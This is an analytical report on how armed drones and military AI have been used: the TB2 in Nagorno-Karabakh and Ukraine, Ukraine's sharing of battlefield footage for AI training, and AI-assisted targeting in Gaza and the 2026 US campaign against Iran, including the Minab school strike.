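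Ukraine then changed how it used the TB2. Crews kept the drone beyond the reach of Russian defences and used its cameras to guide other drones to their targets. They also moved TB2s to the coast, where the drones had some success against fast Russian boats, according to Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions*.

Small drones took over much of the work near the front, although they were no harder to stop. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine lost 90 percent of the drones it flew before July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare. Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, survived three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones survived six. These figures come from Ukrainian military data that outsiders cannot check. The study found that cheap fixed-wing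 drones were the most useful because shooting them down was an inefficient use of Russian weapons.

Some made-up prices show why this matters. Suppose a quadcopter costs $2,000 and each flight lasts half an hour. If it survives three flights, each hour in the air costs about $1,300. A $5 million drone that flies for 27 hours per flight would have to survive about 140 full flights to match that. If it survived only six, each hour would cost 23 times as much as the quadcopter's. Better cameras and a longer range might justify a higher cost, but only where the risk of losing the aircraft is low. That fits how Ukraine ended up using the TB2.

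Crews also found ways to help small drones survive longer. Skilled pilots programmed routes that used hills and other terrain as cover. Both armies later relied heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching through the drone's camera. Some newer models have AI-based guidance, and some trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect.

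For three years, dense air defences and jamming prevented both armies from using aircraft or drones to cut enemy troops off from their supplies. In 2025 Russia began to do this to a limited extent with adapted FPV drones and loitering munitions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. Ukraine has been expanding its use of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. In April 2026 its defence minister said operators could now control them from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026).

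Adaptation has even made the TB2 useful again, though so far only in a few places. After years of Ukrainian attacks on Russian radars and missile batteries in Crimea and Kherson, TB2s hit three Russian vessels along the coast between June and September 2025. In 2026, Telegrafi's *Bayraktar TB2 ukrainas shkatërrojnë tre dronë detarë rusë në Detin e Zi* reported a Ukrainian claim that a TB2 had destroyed three Russian naval drones in the Black Sea. A lost advantage can therefore return if the opponent's countermeasure stops working.

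### Sales outlasted the battlefield advantage

The TB2's effectiveness in combat, its maker's sales and its influence on other armies have followed very different timetables.

| Outcome | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over Armenia | TB2s destroyed much of Armenia's heavy equipment | Most of a 44-day war, weakening towards the end |
| Strike role in Ukraine | Russian defences ended regular attacks near the front | About ten months, with a limited return from June 2025 |
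| Baykar's exports | A record $2.2 billion in 2025 | Still strong five years after the 2020 war |
| Other countries' drone spending | Governments have put more money into small drones and defences against them | Still growing in 2026 |

Baykar says it has agreements to sell the TB2 to 36 countries and a larger drone, the Akinci, to 16, according to Daily Sabah's *Bayraktar TB2 hits targets with kamikaze drones in new test*. It counts 39 customer countries in total, so at least 13 of the 16 Akinci customers also have a TB2 agreement. This repeat business could be a form of path dependence, because an air force that already has Baykar's ground stations and trained crews has a reason to buy from the company again. The overlap could also reflect similar needs or good relations with Turkey.

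The export figures don't show how much the 2020 victory contributed. Azerbaijan and Ukraine both had the TB2 before it became famous, and the $2.2 billion covers all of Baykar's exports. The victory was surely good advertising, but a fair test of its effect on sales would need a similar drone without such a victory. Many customers may also have chosen sensibly, since Bendett's general view is that drones like the TB2 work well against opponents without sophisticated air defences, and most countries are not preparing to fight Russia.

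Baykar is also adapting the TB2 to the kind of war that followed. In a recent test, a TB2 carrying 16 FPV drones released two and relayed their pilots' commands. Both drones hit their targets. FPV drones normally have a radio range of about 15 kilometres, according to Geekweek's *Legenda Ukrainy straszy Rosję. Rój dronów pod skrzydłami Bayraktara TB2*. A TB2 could extend this range while staying farther from enemy missiles, though no opponent tried to shoot it down or jam it during the test.

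The recent growth in other countries' drone spending has more to do with Ukraine's small drones than with the TB2. European governments committed €1.5 billion in military aid for drone production for Ukraine in the first four months of 2026, compared with €1.24 billion in all of 2025, according to Kiel Institute figures in Mitk.am's *Եվրոպական ռազմական օգնությունը խթանում է Ուկրաինայի անօդաչու թռչող սարքերի բումը* (2026). Finland, Denmark and Britain are making drones with Ukrainian companies. Japan has signed a contract for Ukrainian drones, and Ukraine's own orders for FPV drones in 2026 are already 54 percent above the total for 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026).

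Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026) reports that Ukraine has also signed drone agreements with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and that the United States has deployed Ukrainian anti-drone technology at a Saudi air base. All this is evidence about spending, and an army can buy thousands of drones without changing its doctrine. Changes in training and organisation would be better evidence of a lasting effect, but they are much harder to observe from outside.

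### Did drones revolutionise war?

Long before the TB2 became famous, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. Calcara and colleagues accept that drones succeeded in conventional fighting in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to some sceptics' expectations. They propose a theory to explain why drones succeed in some wars and fail in others.

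Calcara and colleagues argue that since the 1960s radars and guided missiles have made air warfare so lethal that aircraft and air defences both have to hide while searching for each other. In their view, drones join this contest without ending it. They expect drones to work when a skilled force supports them with jamming, artillery and reconnaissance against a weak defender, and to fail against a strong one. Using the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they tested and rejected three claims: that drones favour the attacker, that they help weaker armies to match stronger ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

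Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) argues the opposite, that the TB2 changed warfare irreversibly because a light and fairly cheap drone had found and destroyed modern missile and jamming systems with few losses. Oryx's own list only partly supports this argument. All 19 missile systems that the TB2 destroyed in Nagorno-Karabakh were Osas and Strela-10s, both Soviet-era short-range types. In every case where Oryx could identify the weapon, loitering munitions destroyed the more capable S-300 and Tor systems.

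The war in Ukraine supports Calcara and colleagues' view of the TB2, since the same aircraft failed there against a better-organised defence. Drones also remain vulnerable in long-range attacks. In one large Russian attack in April 2026, Ukraine stopped 636 drones while 20 hit their targets, according to Reuters figures that Info.sk reported. About 3 percent of the drones got through, compared with 28 percent of the missiles. But a defender still has to pay to stop the rest, and cheap drones can wear down a defence even when few get through.

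Whether drones help the weaker side is harder to judge. Russia's advance had slowed markedly by mid-2026, which suggests that a smaller army can use drones to hold off a larger one. But Ukraine also had Western aid and rapid-reaction troops, and in February 2026 Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite internet service. Russia has a large drone force too, so the two sides' drones may partly offset each other.

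Drones now do much of the killing that artillery and tanks used to do, though close combat hasn't disappeared. A sergeant in a Ukrainian battalion told Azattyk that drones carry out about 70 percent of strikes at the front, but this is one soldier's estimate and it includes reconnaissance drones and ground robots. The military writer Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution*, calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold territory. He is right that they can't do this alone, but stopping an enemy from taking territory also matters strategically.

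Calcara and colleagues were careful to limit their study to the drones of the time, and looked mainly at aircraft weighing more than 600 kilograms. But they went too far in suggesting that, because they had already examined the heaviest users of drones, other wars were unlikely to show a transformation. Ukraine made about 4.5 million drones in 2025 by its own estimate, a scale that none of their cases approached. *The drone revolution*, a later academic article, argues that the debate leaves little room between enthusiasts and sceptics. The evidence up to 2026 supports a position between the two. Drones have changed how soldiers fight and move near the front, but air defence, jamming and infantry still limit what drones can achieve.

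Azerbaijan's victory probably did little to cause the change. FPV drones came from racing and hobby filming, and the Mavics that Ukraine used in 2022 were consumer products. Both had a large civilian market, and Horowitz's theory predicts that technologies with such a market spread quickly. Ukraine would have had strong reasons to use them even if nobody had heard of the TB2.

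## Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has collected footage of real tanks and soldiers in combat throughout Russia's full-scale invasion, and in 2026 its government began to let Ukrainian companies and selected allies train AI on it. Such footage is much harder to get than small drones, which anyone with enough money can buy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, called the collection "unmatched anywhere else in the world", according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. If he is right, Ukraine may have a first-mover advantage that rivals cannot simply buy. As with any deployment flywheel, the advantage would last only if the data kept improving Ukraine's weapons more than rivals' own data improved theirs.

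### Five million frames

Most of the training data comes from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that AI processes more than 100,000 drone video streams in DELTA each month. DELTA also records strike results, and according to the ministry, more than 6,600 enemy targets are hit every day. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* states that thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield supply the images.

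The team behind DELTA has turned part of this material into Avengers Labs, a training platform that holds five million video stills with the objects in them marked and labelled by type. The stills show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry, reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia now builds as the Geran.

Some news reports misreport the five million frames as five million videos, including Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article. At 25 frames per second, five million consecutive frames would last less than 56 hours. The German broadcaster DW puts the archive of combat drone footage at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added every day. If both figures are right, Ukraine has labelled roughly one frame in 36,000. Annotators have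 good reasons to skip most of the rest, since much of it presumably shows empty fields and neighbouring frames are almost identical. But the figures suggest that Ukraine has far more footage than it can label.

Glavnoe's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу* describes how a company trains a model on the platform. The company picks a category from a menu, such as tanks in winter, lorries at night or Russian drones filmed with thermal cameras. The model trains on thousands or tens of thousands of matching images until it can find such objects by itself. Its score depends on how often it raises false alarms and misses targets. The company can then install the model on the onboard computer of a drone, ground robot or boat, where "tanks" may appear as an option on the operator's menu.

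The ministry describes two common uses. In terminal guidance, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the last part of the flight. In the second use, a drone enters an assigned area and finds a target without help. Terminal guidance is the smaller step toward autonomy, and it addresses a weakness of radio-controlled drones, which often lose their signal as they descend or come close to a jammer. 24 Kanal's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* reports that a drone with such an AI model can complete its attack even if jamming has cut the radio link.

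### Who may train on the data

Ukraine opened its data in stages, through two platforms. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, belongs to Brave1, the government's coordinator for defence technology. It started with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, to help developers build interceptor drones. It runs on software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

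| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January | Brave1 Dataroom opens to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check |
| 12 March | Cabinet Resolution 310 sets the rules for training on the ministry's data, including for foreign partners |
| April | Ukraine announces that German partners will get data from DELTA |
| August | Ukrainian companies gain access to Avengers Labs, and Britain signs an agreement to join |
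| 25 September | Britain invites up to a dozen companies to propose projects |
| November | Denmark signs an access agreement, and the ministry announces that it will integrate the two platforms |

More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to Dataroom in June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. By 26 November, more than 130 companies had joined and built over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to OBOZ.UA's *Украина объединит две оборонные платформы для перехвата дронов* (2026), which cited a ministry statement. Avengers Labs has fewer users, about 30 Ukrainian companies, according to the New York Times article.

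Outsiders can train AI models on the data but cannot take it away. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of Resolution 310 by the law firm Asters, explains that nobody may extract, copy or pass on the ministry's material. The ministry reviews each application within 30 days, and permission is non-exclusive. Access is free for Ukrainian companies. It is also free for foreign companies, but they must give Ukraine's armed forces licences for the software they develop with the data, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. DW calls the arrangement "direct access", which is misleading because companies train their models in a closed computing environment and cannot download the footage.

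*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays sharing the data to protect personnel who are still fighting. Because of the delay, Ukraine's own forces can work with fresher data than their partners, which is an advantage if the data loses value quickly.

Ukrainian footage is also available outside Avengers Labs. In June the American start-up Enabled Intelligence added half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video to its library for training AI, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). That is a quarter of DW's figure for the government's archive. Ukraine therefore does not fully control its data, although a buyer of raw footage still has to find and label the useful parts.

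### Claims about accuracy

Ukrainian officials and companies have published some impressive figures for AI trained on combat data. None of them is a hit rate.

| Claim | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects 70% of enemy targets in real time | Ministry of Defence | Finding targets in drone video |
| Fewer than 5% false alarms | A company that uses Avengers Labs | Errors during training |
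| 95% of an interception automated | Ministry of Defence, about a Brave1 company | Share of the process that needs no operator |

The ministry does not explain how it calculated the 70 percent figure. The calculation requires a count of the targets in the video, which would omit any vehicle hidden so well that both the software and the analysts missed it. The true rate could therefore be lower, especially for camouflaged equipment.

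The false-alarm figure could be the share of non-targets that the model wrongly flags or the share of its alerts that are wrong. Suppose a model looks at 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets, and finds 70 of them. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 495 false alarms, and only about one alert in eight is correct. If 5 percent of its alerts are wrong, 19 out of 20 are correct. An operator could rely on the model in the second case, but in the first would waste many drones unless someone checked each alert. In either case, performance in training may not carry over to new terrain.

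A system that automates 95 percent of an interception could still miss most of its targets. The ministry says interceptor drones are already destroying Shaheds autonomously, which is evidence that the technology can work but does not show how often it succeeds.

Measured hit rates for the same drones with and without terminal guidance would be much more useful, but the official announcements about the two platforms don't include them. The improvement would also vary from place to place. For example, of 100 radio-controlled drones, 30 might hit their targets, 40 might lose their signal in the final approach and 30 might fail for other reasons. If guidance turned half of the lost-signal cases into hits, the hit rate would rise from 30 to 50 percent. On a part of the front with less jamming, where only 10 drones lose their signal, the same software would add 5 hits. Drones controlled through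 fibre-optic cables have no radio signal to lose, so the software would save none of them from jamming. A company's accurate measurement of a large improvement could therefore mislead buyers who expect to fight in different conditions.

### What an early data lead is worth after a year

Each additional batch of similar data improves a model less than the one before. A thousand images of a tank in open country may be enough to teach a model the tank's shape, and a thousand more of the same kind will add little. The remaining mistakes come from rarer sights that ordinary footage seldom includes, such as a vehicle half covered by a net at dusk. The frames are also less varied than their number suggests. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* says that its millions of frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there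 were five million frames from 50,000 flights, each flight would supply an average of 100, and many of those would show the same scene.

Data also ages, as armies bring in new equipment, change their camouflage and find new ways to jam. A simple calculation shows what this does to a head start. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Ukraine or Russia. A leader holds 800 units of useful data and a rival holds 100. Each gathers another 100 units every quarter, while a fixed share of the existing stock loses its value. For each side:

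next quarter's stock = (1 − share lost) × this quarter's stock + 100

The last column of the table depends on one further assumption, that a model misses a fifth fewer targets each time the amount of useful data doubles.

| Situation | Leader's stock | Rival's stock | Ratio | Leader's misses for every 100 by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 100 | 8.0 | 51 |
| After four quarters, no ageing | 1,200 | 500 | 2.4 | 75 |
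| After four quarters, 5% lost per quarter | 1,023 | 452 | 2.3 | 77 |
| After four quarters, 50% lost per quarter | 238 | 194 | 1.2 | 94 |

Even at the start, having eight times as much data only halves the leader's misses. Within a year, the leader's data advantage falls from eight times to 2.4 times even without ageing, because the rival now collects as much as the leader. Slow ageing hardly changes this ratio. When 5 percent of the data is lost each quarter, the leader's margin shrinks from 700 units to 570. Fast ageing shrinks it to 44, which removes most of the head start.

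If data ages at all, the starting stocks in this example don't matter in the long run. Each side's stock approaches 100 divided by the share lost per quarter, which is 2,000 units with slow ageing and 200 with fast ageing. A lead can last only if one side keeps collecting more. If the leader gathered 200 units a quarter instead of 100, it would end up with twice the rival's useful stock at either rate of ageing. Ukraine's daily intake of footage may therefore matter more than everything it filmed in the early years of the war.

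The best recent evidence on how fast battlefield technology changes comes from Russian long-range drones, not from drone software. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes a Defence Ministry institution that takes apart captured Russian weapons. Researchers there, speaking anonymously, estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop. Russia can make further changes after two or three months, so it may have made one to three more modifications by the time Ukraine can counter one version.

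The drones on the institution's tables also suggest that some kinds of data become outdated faster than others. From the outside, Russia's Gerans still look much like the Iranian drones of autumn 2022, so old pictures may still help a model recognise them. But Russia has repeatedly changed their navigation and communications, usually after Ukraine found a way to disrupt them. Newer jet-powered versions also fly faster and higher. Records of how the propeller-driven Geran moved, or of which signals disrupted it, are probably much less useful against these versions. As a rough guess, data on the shape of equipment is closer to the slow case in the table, and data on jamming and tactics is closer to the fast case.

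### Russia's data

Russia also collects combat data. 24 Kanal reports that Russia is using it to adapt its own systems for locking on to targets, though it is unclear how much of the data it shares with China or Iran. Russia and Ukraine have both used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones. A Russian one killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine in July 2026, according to Glavnoe. Russia has published nothing comparable to Ukraine's figures for frames and companies, so outsiders cannot say which side has the better data.

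Some Gerans now carry a camera and a Chinese-made modem that relays video and commands from one drone to another. This lets operators change targets in flight and follow moving ones such as trains. Russia could also record the video from each attack, including those that Ukrainian defences stop, but public evidence doesn't show whether it trains AI on such recordings.

Early knowledge of an opponent's equipment is also of limited use without the capacity to respond. In 2025 the Ukrainian institution obtained an intact jet-powered Geran that had run out of fuel and landed in sand. It also had the camera and the modem. The researchers could see what Russia was trying but could not tell whether it would build such drones in large numbers. Jet-powered drones have attacked Ukraine daily since the summer of 2026. The researchers blame their slowness mostly on their institution's small size, and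 think Russia probably has similar institutions several times larger.

Neither army should therefore expect its data to give it a lasting lead over the other. Countries that have stayed out of the war, however, have no combat footage from it unless someone shares it with them. The two archives would also interest different buyers. Ukraine has mostly filmed Russian equipment, which European armies want to recognise. Russia has presumably filmed a great deal of Western equipment in Ukrainian hands, which would be useful to any country preparing to fight the United States or its allies.

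### Assets that may outlast the footage

If data ages within months, the ability to replace it quickly is worth more than the archive. When Russia changes a drone, Ukraine needs people who notice the change, label new examples and retrain the model before the next version appears. Experienced annotators help because they know how a particular launcher looks through a thermal camera or under a net. It also helps that one team builds both DELTA and Avengers Labs, because new footage does not have to pass through another agency before engineers can train on it.

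Testing may last longer still. Resolution 489, adopted in April 2026, allows the Defence Ministry to buy a small quantity of a new product under a simplified procedure and give it to selected units for use in combat. A report on the units' experience then helps the ministry decide whether to buy more. According to the ministry, new products previously reached units haphazardly. In July, Airbus agreed to put its technologies through Brave1's "Test in Ukraine" programme (Airbus, 2026). A company can learn things from such a trial that it could not learn from footage, such as whether a tired crew can operate its drone under fire. But the trials depend on the war even more than the data does. When the fighting ends, Ukraine will keep its test ranges and experienced staff but lose the opponent that makes its tests so realistic.

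Fedorov called the data a "card" in Ukraine's negotiations with other countries, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, also see the data as a source of bargaining power and recommend the approach to other countries. Britain has offered Ukraine access to its universities, researchers and technology companies in return. Denmark was preparing a €645 million package of military aid when it agreed to join, according to UA.News' *Ukraine and Denmark will jointly develop military technologies based on AI*, though it might well have given this aid anyway. The policy has continued since Fedorov, its main sponsor, ceased to be minister, and his successor, Yevhen Khmara, signed the Danish letter of intent.

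The ageing of battlefield data may strengthen Ukraine's bargaining position while the war continues. A British company keeps the model it has trained but not the data, so it needs access again when Russian equipment changes. If the footage kept its value for decades, one training run might be enough for most partners. After a ceasefire, ageing would weaken Ukraine's position because no new data would replace the old. An archive that lost half its value each quarter would be worth 6 percent of its original value after a year, while one that lost 5 percent each quarter would still be worth 81 percent. Ukraine therefore has good reason to obtain long-term commitments now, such as licences that include later versions of the software.

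### Using the models in other wars

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, has warned that Ukrainian data may be less effective in conflicts with other weapons and equipment, Slovo i Dilo reports. A model trained on images of thousands of Russian tanks will not necessarily recognise a Chinese landing craft. Images of snow, forest and ploughed fields are also poor training data for desert or open sea, and a camera at a different height or with a different lens will record the same vehicle differently.

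Some of what a model learns should still carry over. Developers commonly start with a model trained on one kind of image and adjust it with a smaller number of new ones. An army in another region might therefore need a few thousand local examples instead of a few million. It could test in advance whether this works well enough for weapons by training one model on Ukrainian images plus local ones and another on ordinary civilian images plus local ones, then comparing their mistakes on local footage that wasn't used to train either. If the two did about equally well, Ukraine's data would have added little in that region.

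Ukraine's data on Shahed drones is probably the most promising for use elsewhere. Iran uses Shaheds in the Middle East, so defenders there face a drone that Ukraine has filmed for years, often against the same plain background of sky. In March 2026 four Middle Eastern states asked for help against Iran's Shaheds, and Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists. The request is good evidence that Ukraine's experience is useful elsewhere, but the states asked for people, who can adapt to local conditions in ways a trained model cannot. Russia's changes to the Geran, its version of the Shahed, may also make Ukraine's newest data less relevant to the versions Iran builds.

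Models of an enemy's behaviour are likely to transfer least well to other wars. Ukraine and NATO have developed one that predicts Russian drone attacks, according to Slovo i Dilo. It must depend on how Russia chooses its routes, timing and targets, all of which Russia can change.

One of Britain's first pilot projects combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders. In August the UK government said it was about to install the system at a British defence site, to guard against protesters and people gathering intelligence. Detecting footsteps near a British fence is very different from detecting armoured vehicles in Donbas, so the results would be a demanding test of how much the Ukrainian data contributes.

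## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps a drone recognise and hit a target near the end of its flight. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used AI at an earlier stage, to help decide which people and places to attack. Israel's campaign began in October 2023 and the American one in February 2026, so American officers had more than two years to study Israel's methods. If they copied those methods, the earlier campaign shaped the later one. But armies can arrive at similar methods separately, and the American targeting software is older than the war in Gaza.

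### The Gospel and Lavender

Much of what outsiders know about Israel's systems comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Both rely on unnamed sources from Israeli intelligence. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an AI system that proposes targets almost automatically. According to The Conversation, it looks for buildings and facilities that militants may be using.

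The Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, according to Abraham (2024). Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, puts the number at up to 37,000. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, present 20 seconds as typical of the reviewers, but the figure in the extract comes from one person. They also report that officers estimated Lavender's error rate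 at 10 percent.

If that estimate was right for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review everyone in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, 20 officers would need most of a year. An army that wants to use such a list quickly therefore needs many reviewers or very short reviews.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to check each target independently. The written rules could require this even if some officers ignored them. Nobody outside the military can check, because Israel has not published the system's records.

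### The air campaign against Iran

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and ended with a ceasefire in April. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total after 38 days was over 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry call these "strikes", but the military counted targets, and one target may need several strikes. General Dan Caine said in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) that about 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces attacked them in real time.

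Planners worked in the Maven Smart System, whose language functions still ran on Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven and Claude together to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets for the first day. Hvylya, relaying a Washington Post report, adds that the software supplied precise coordinates. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed much less. He said in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot. He did not name the tools, so the details about Claude rest mainly on unnamed sources.

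"Generate" may also overstate what the software did. At least one of the first day's targets, in the southern town of Minab, was a site that American intelligence had classified years earlier. For that target, Maven helped pick an old record from a longer list.

### The school in Minab

The site in Minab was a primary school. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the error is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It is based on interviews with unnamed officials, some of whom worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

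The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore kept its old classification, and planners entered it into Maven with the other possible targets.

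Several checks then failed. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finish the target list. With Maven, work on such lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence, though it is not clear why. Hegseth had also cut civilian harm prevention teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

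Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated alerts telling them to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts appeared on the Pentagon's target-development platform. If both accounts are right, staff ignored these alerts while hoping that Maven would provide a warning.

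Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Kane and Chaudhry also see no discrete AI error so far, and blame outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. AI may still have contributed, since it let planners process a wrong record faster than anyone checked it. Minab was a planned target, which should normally get more scrutiny than one picked during a battle.

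In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Its investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that further inquiries had caused the delay since then. However, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff in October that the report would not be published until after the November elections.

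The Pentagon has also not disclosed how long people spent reviewing each target, or how many of Maven's identifications were correct. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. We can't apply these results to the 13,000 targets, because the test measured the labelling of objects in images, the software has changed since, and people also use other information to choose targets.

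### Copying or a common cause

Israel's first weeks in Gaza lasted about as long as the American campaign in Iran, so their pace is easy to compare. The Gaza figures come from Metagora's *File* (2023), a blog post that tabulates +972's numbers, and the Iran figures come from CENTCOM.

| Campaign | Targets | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
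| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, start of the war in 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026 | 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

Israel kept up the higher rate in Gaza, which is a tiny fraction of Iran's size. The two militaries may count differently, since a target could be one flat or an entire base, but their totals are not obviously on different scales.

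The table also suggests that AI explains only part of the increase. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, reports that AI tools raised the number of targets Israel could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, about a 700-fold increase. Yet Israel attacked only two to four times as many targets per day as in its earlier operations. At 100 a day, the AI tools would have supplied 3,500 of the 15,000 targets. Unless they worked faster, the rest came from other intelligence or from lists Israel already had. AI may therefore matter less for the opening attack than for how long an air force can keep attacking once it has used up its prepared list.

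| | Gaza | Iran | More likely explanation of the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target volume | About 15,000 in 35 days | Over 13,000 in 38 days | Common cause: political demand and faster software |
| Human approval | Officially required; one source reported 20 seconds per target | Officially required; time per target undisclosed | Common cause: long lists and few reviewers |
| Legal review | Military says analysts check each target against the law | Doctrine requires a lawyer's review before approval | Common cause: the same body of law |
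| Accountability | Performance data secret | Inquiry report unpublished | Common cause: military secrecy |

The argument that a common cause explains both campaigns is strongest for the number of targets. The US Army was already adapting Maven for strikes by 2020, three years before the war in Gaza. Both militaries collected more intelligence than their analysts could read, and both governments wanted to strike many targets quickly.

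Long before the war in Gaza, people also trusted military machines too much. Kane and Chaudhry describe how American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode that their operators had learned to trust. Kreps (2025) recounts in *AI on the Frontline* how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes misread signals from its Aegis combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

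The similarity in legal review comes from the law itself. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage, and armies judge this strike by strike. Sullivan points out that total harm can therefore grow enormously without any single decision breaking the rule. If commanders accepted an average of two expected civilian deaths per target, they would accept 100 deaths over 50 targets and 7,000 over 3,500, and each strike would face the same legal test.

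No public evidence shows that the United States took a review procedure from Israel, although it had opportunities to do so. Cooper said that American forces carried out the opening strikes on Iran "together with Israel", according to Israel National News, so officers from the two countries must have coordinated their plans. In 2021, the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 published a book in English, under a pen name, on combining human and artificial intelligence. An American manual or legal memo that cited Israeli practice would be evidence of copying, as would a change in American rules soon after a joint exercise.

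The known systems also did different jobs. Lavender marked individuals, while the target types CENTCOM has published are military sites, headquarters and ships. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams also have a domestic explanation, since he was dismantling units the previous administration had built up.

### How a campaign could become a precedent

Even if the United States did not copy Israel, either campaign could influence later ones, most directly through doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight. American targeting doctrine, in Joint Publication 3-60, requires staff to positively identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves an attack. The time for each step can shrink even if the steps stay the same on paper. If planners then treat a target list produced in minutes as normal, they may assign too few people to a slower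 review in the next war.

Some of this pressure came from policy that predates the Iran campaign. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 presents adoption as a race and requires officials to review the funding of exercises that make too little use of AI. A unit could lose funding for practising without AI, which gives its officers a reason not to maintain the skills to work without it.

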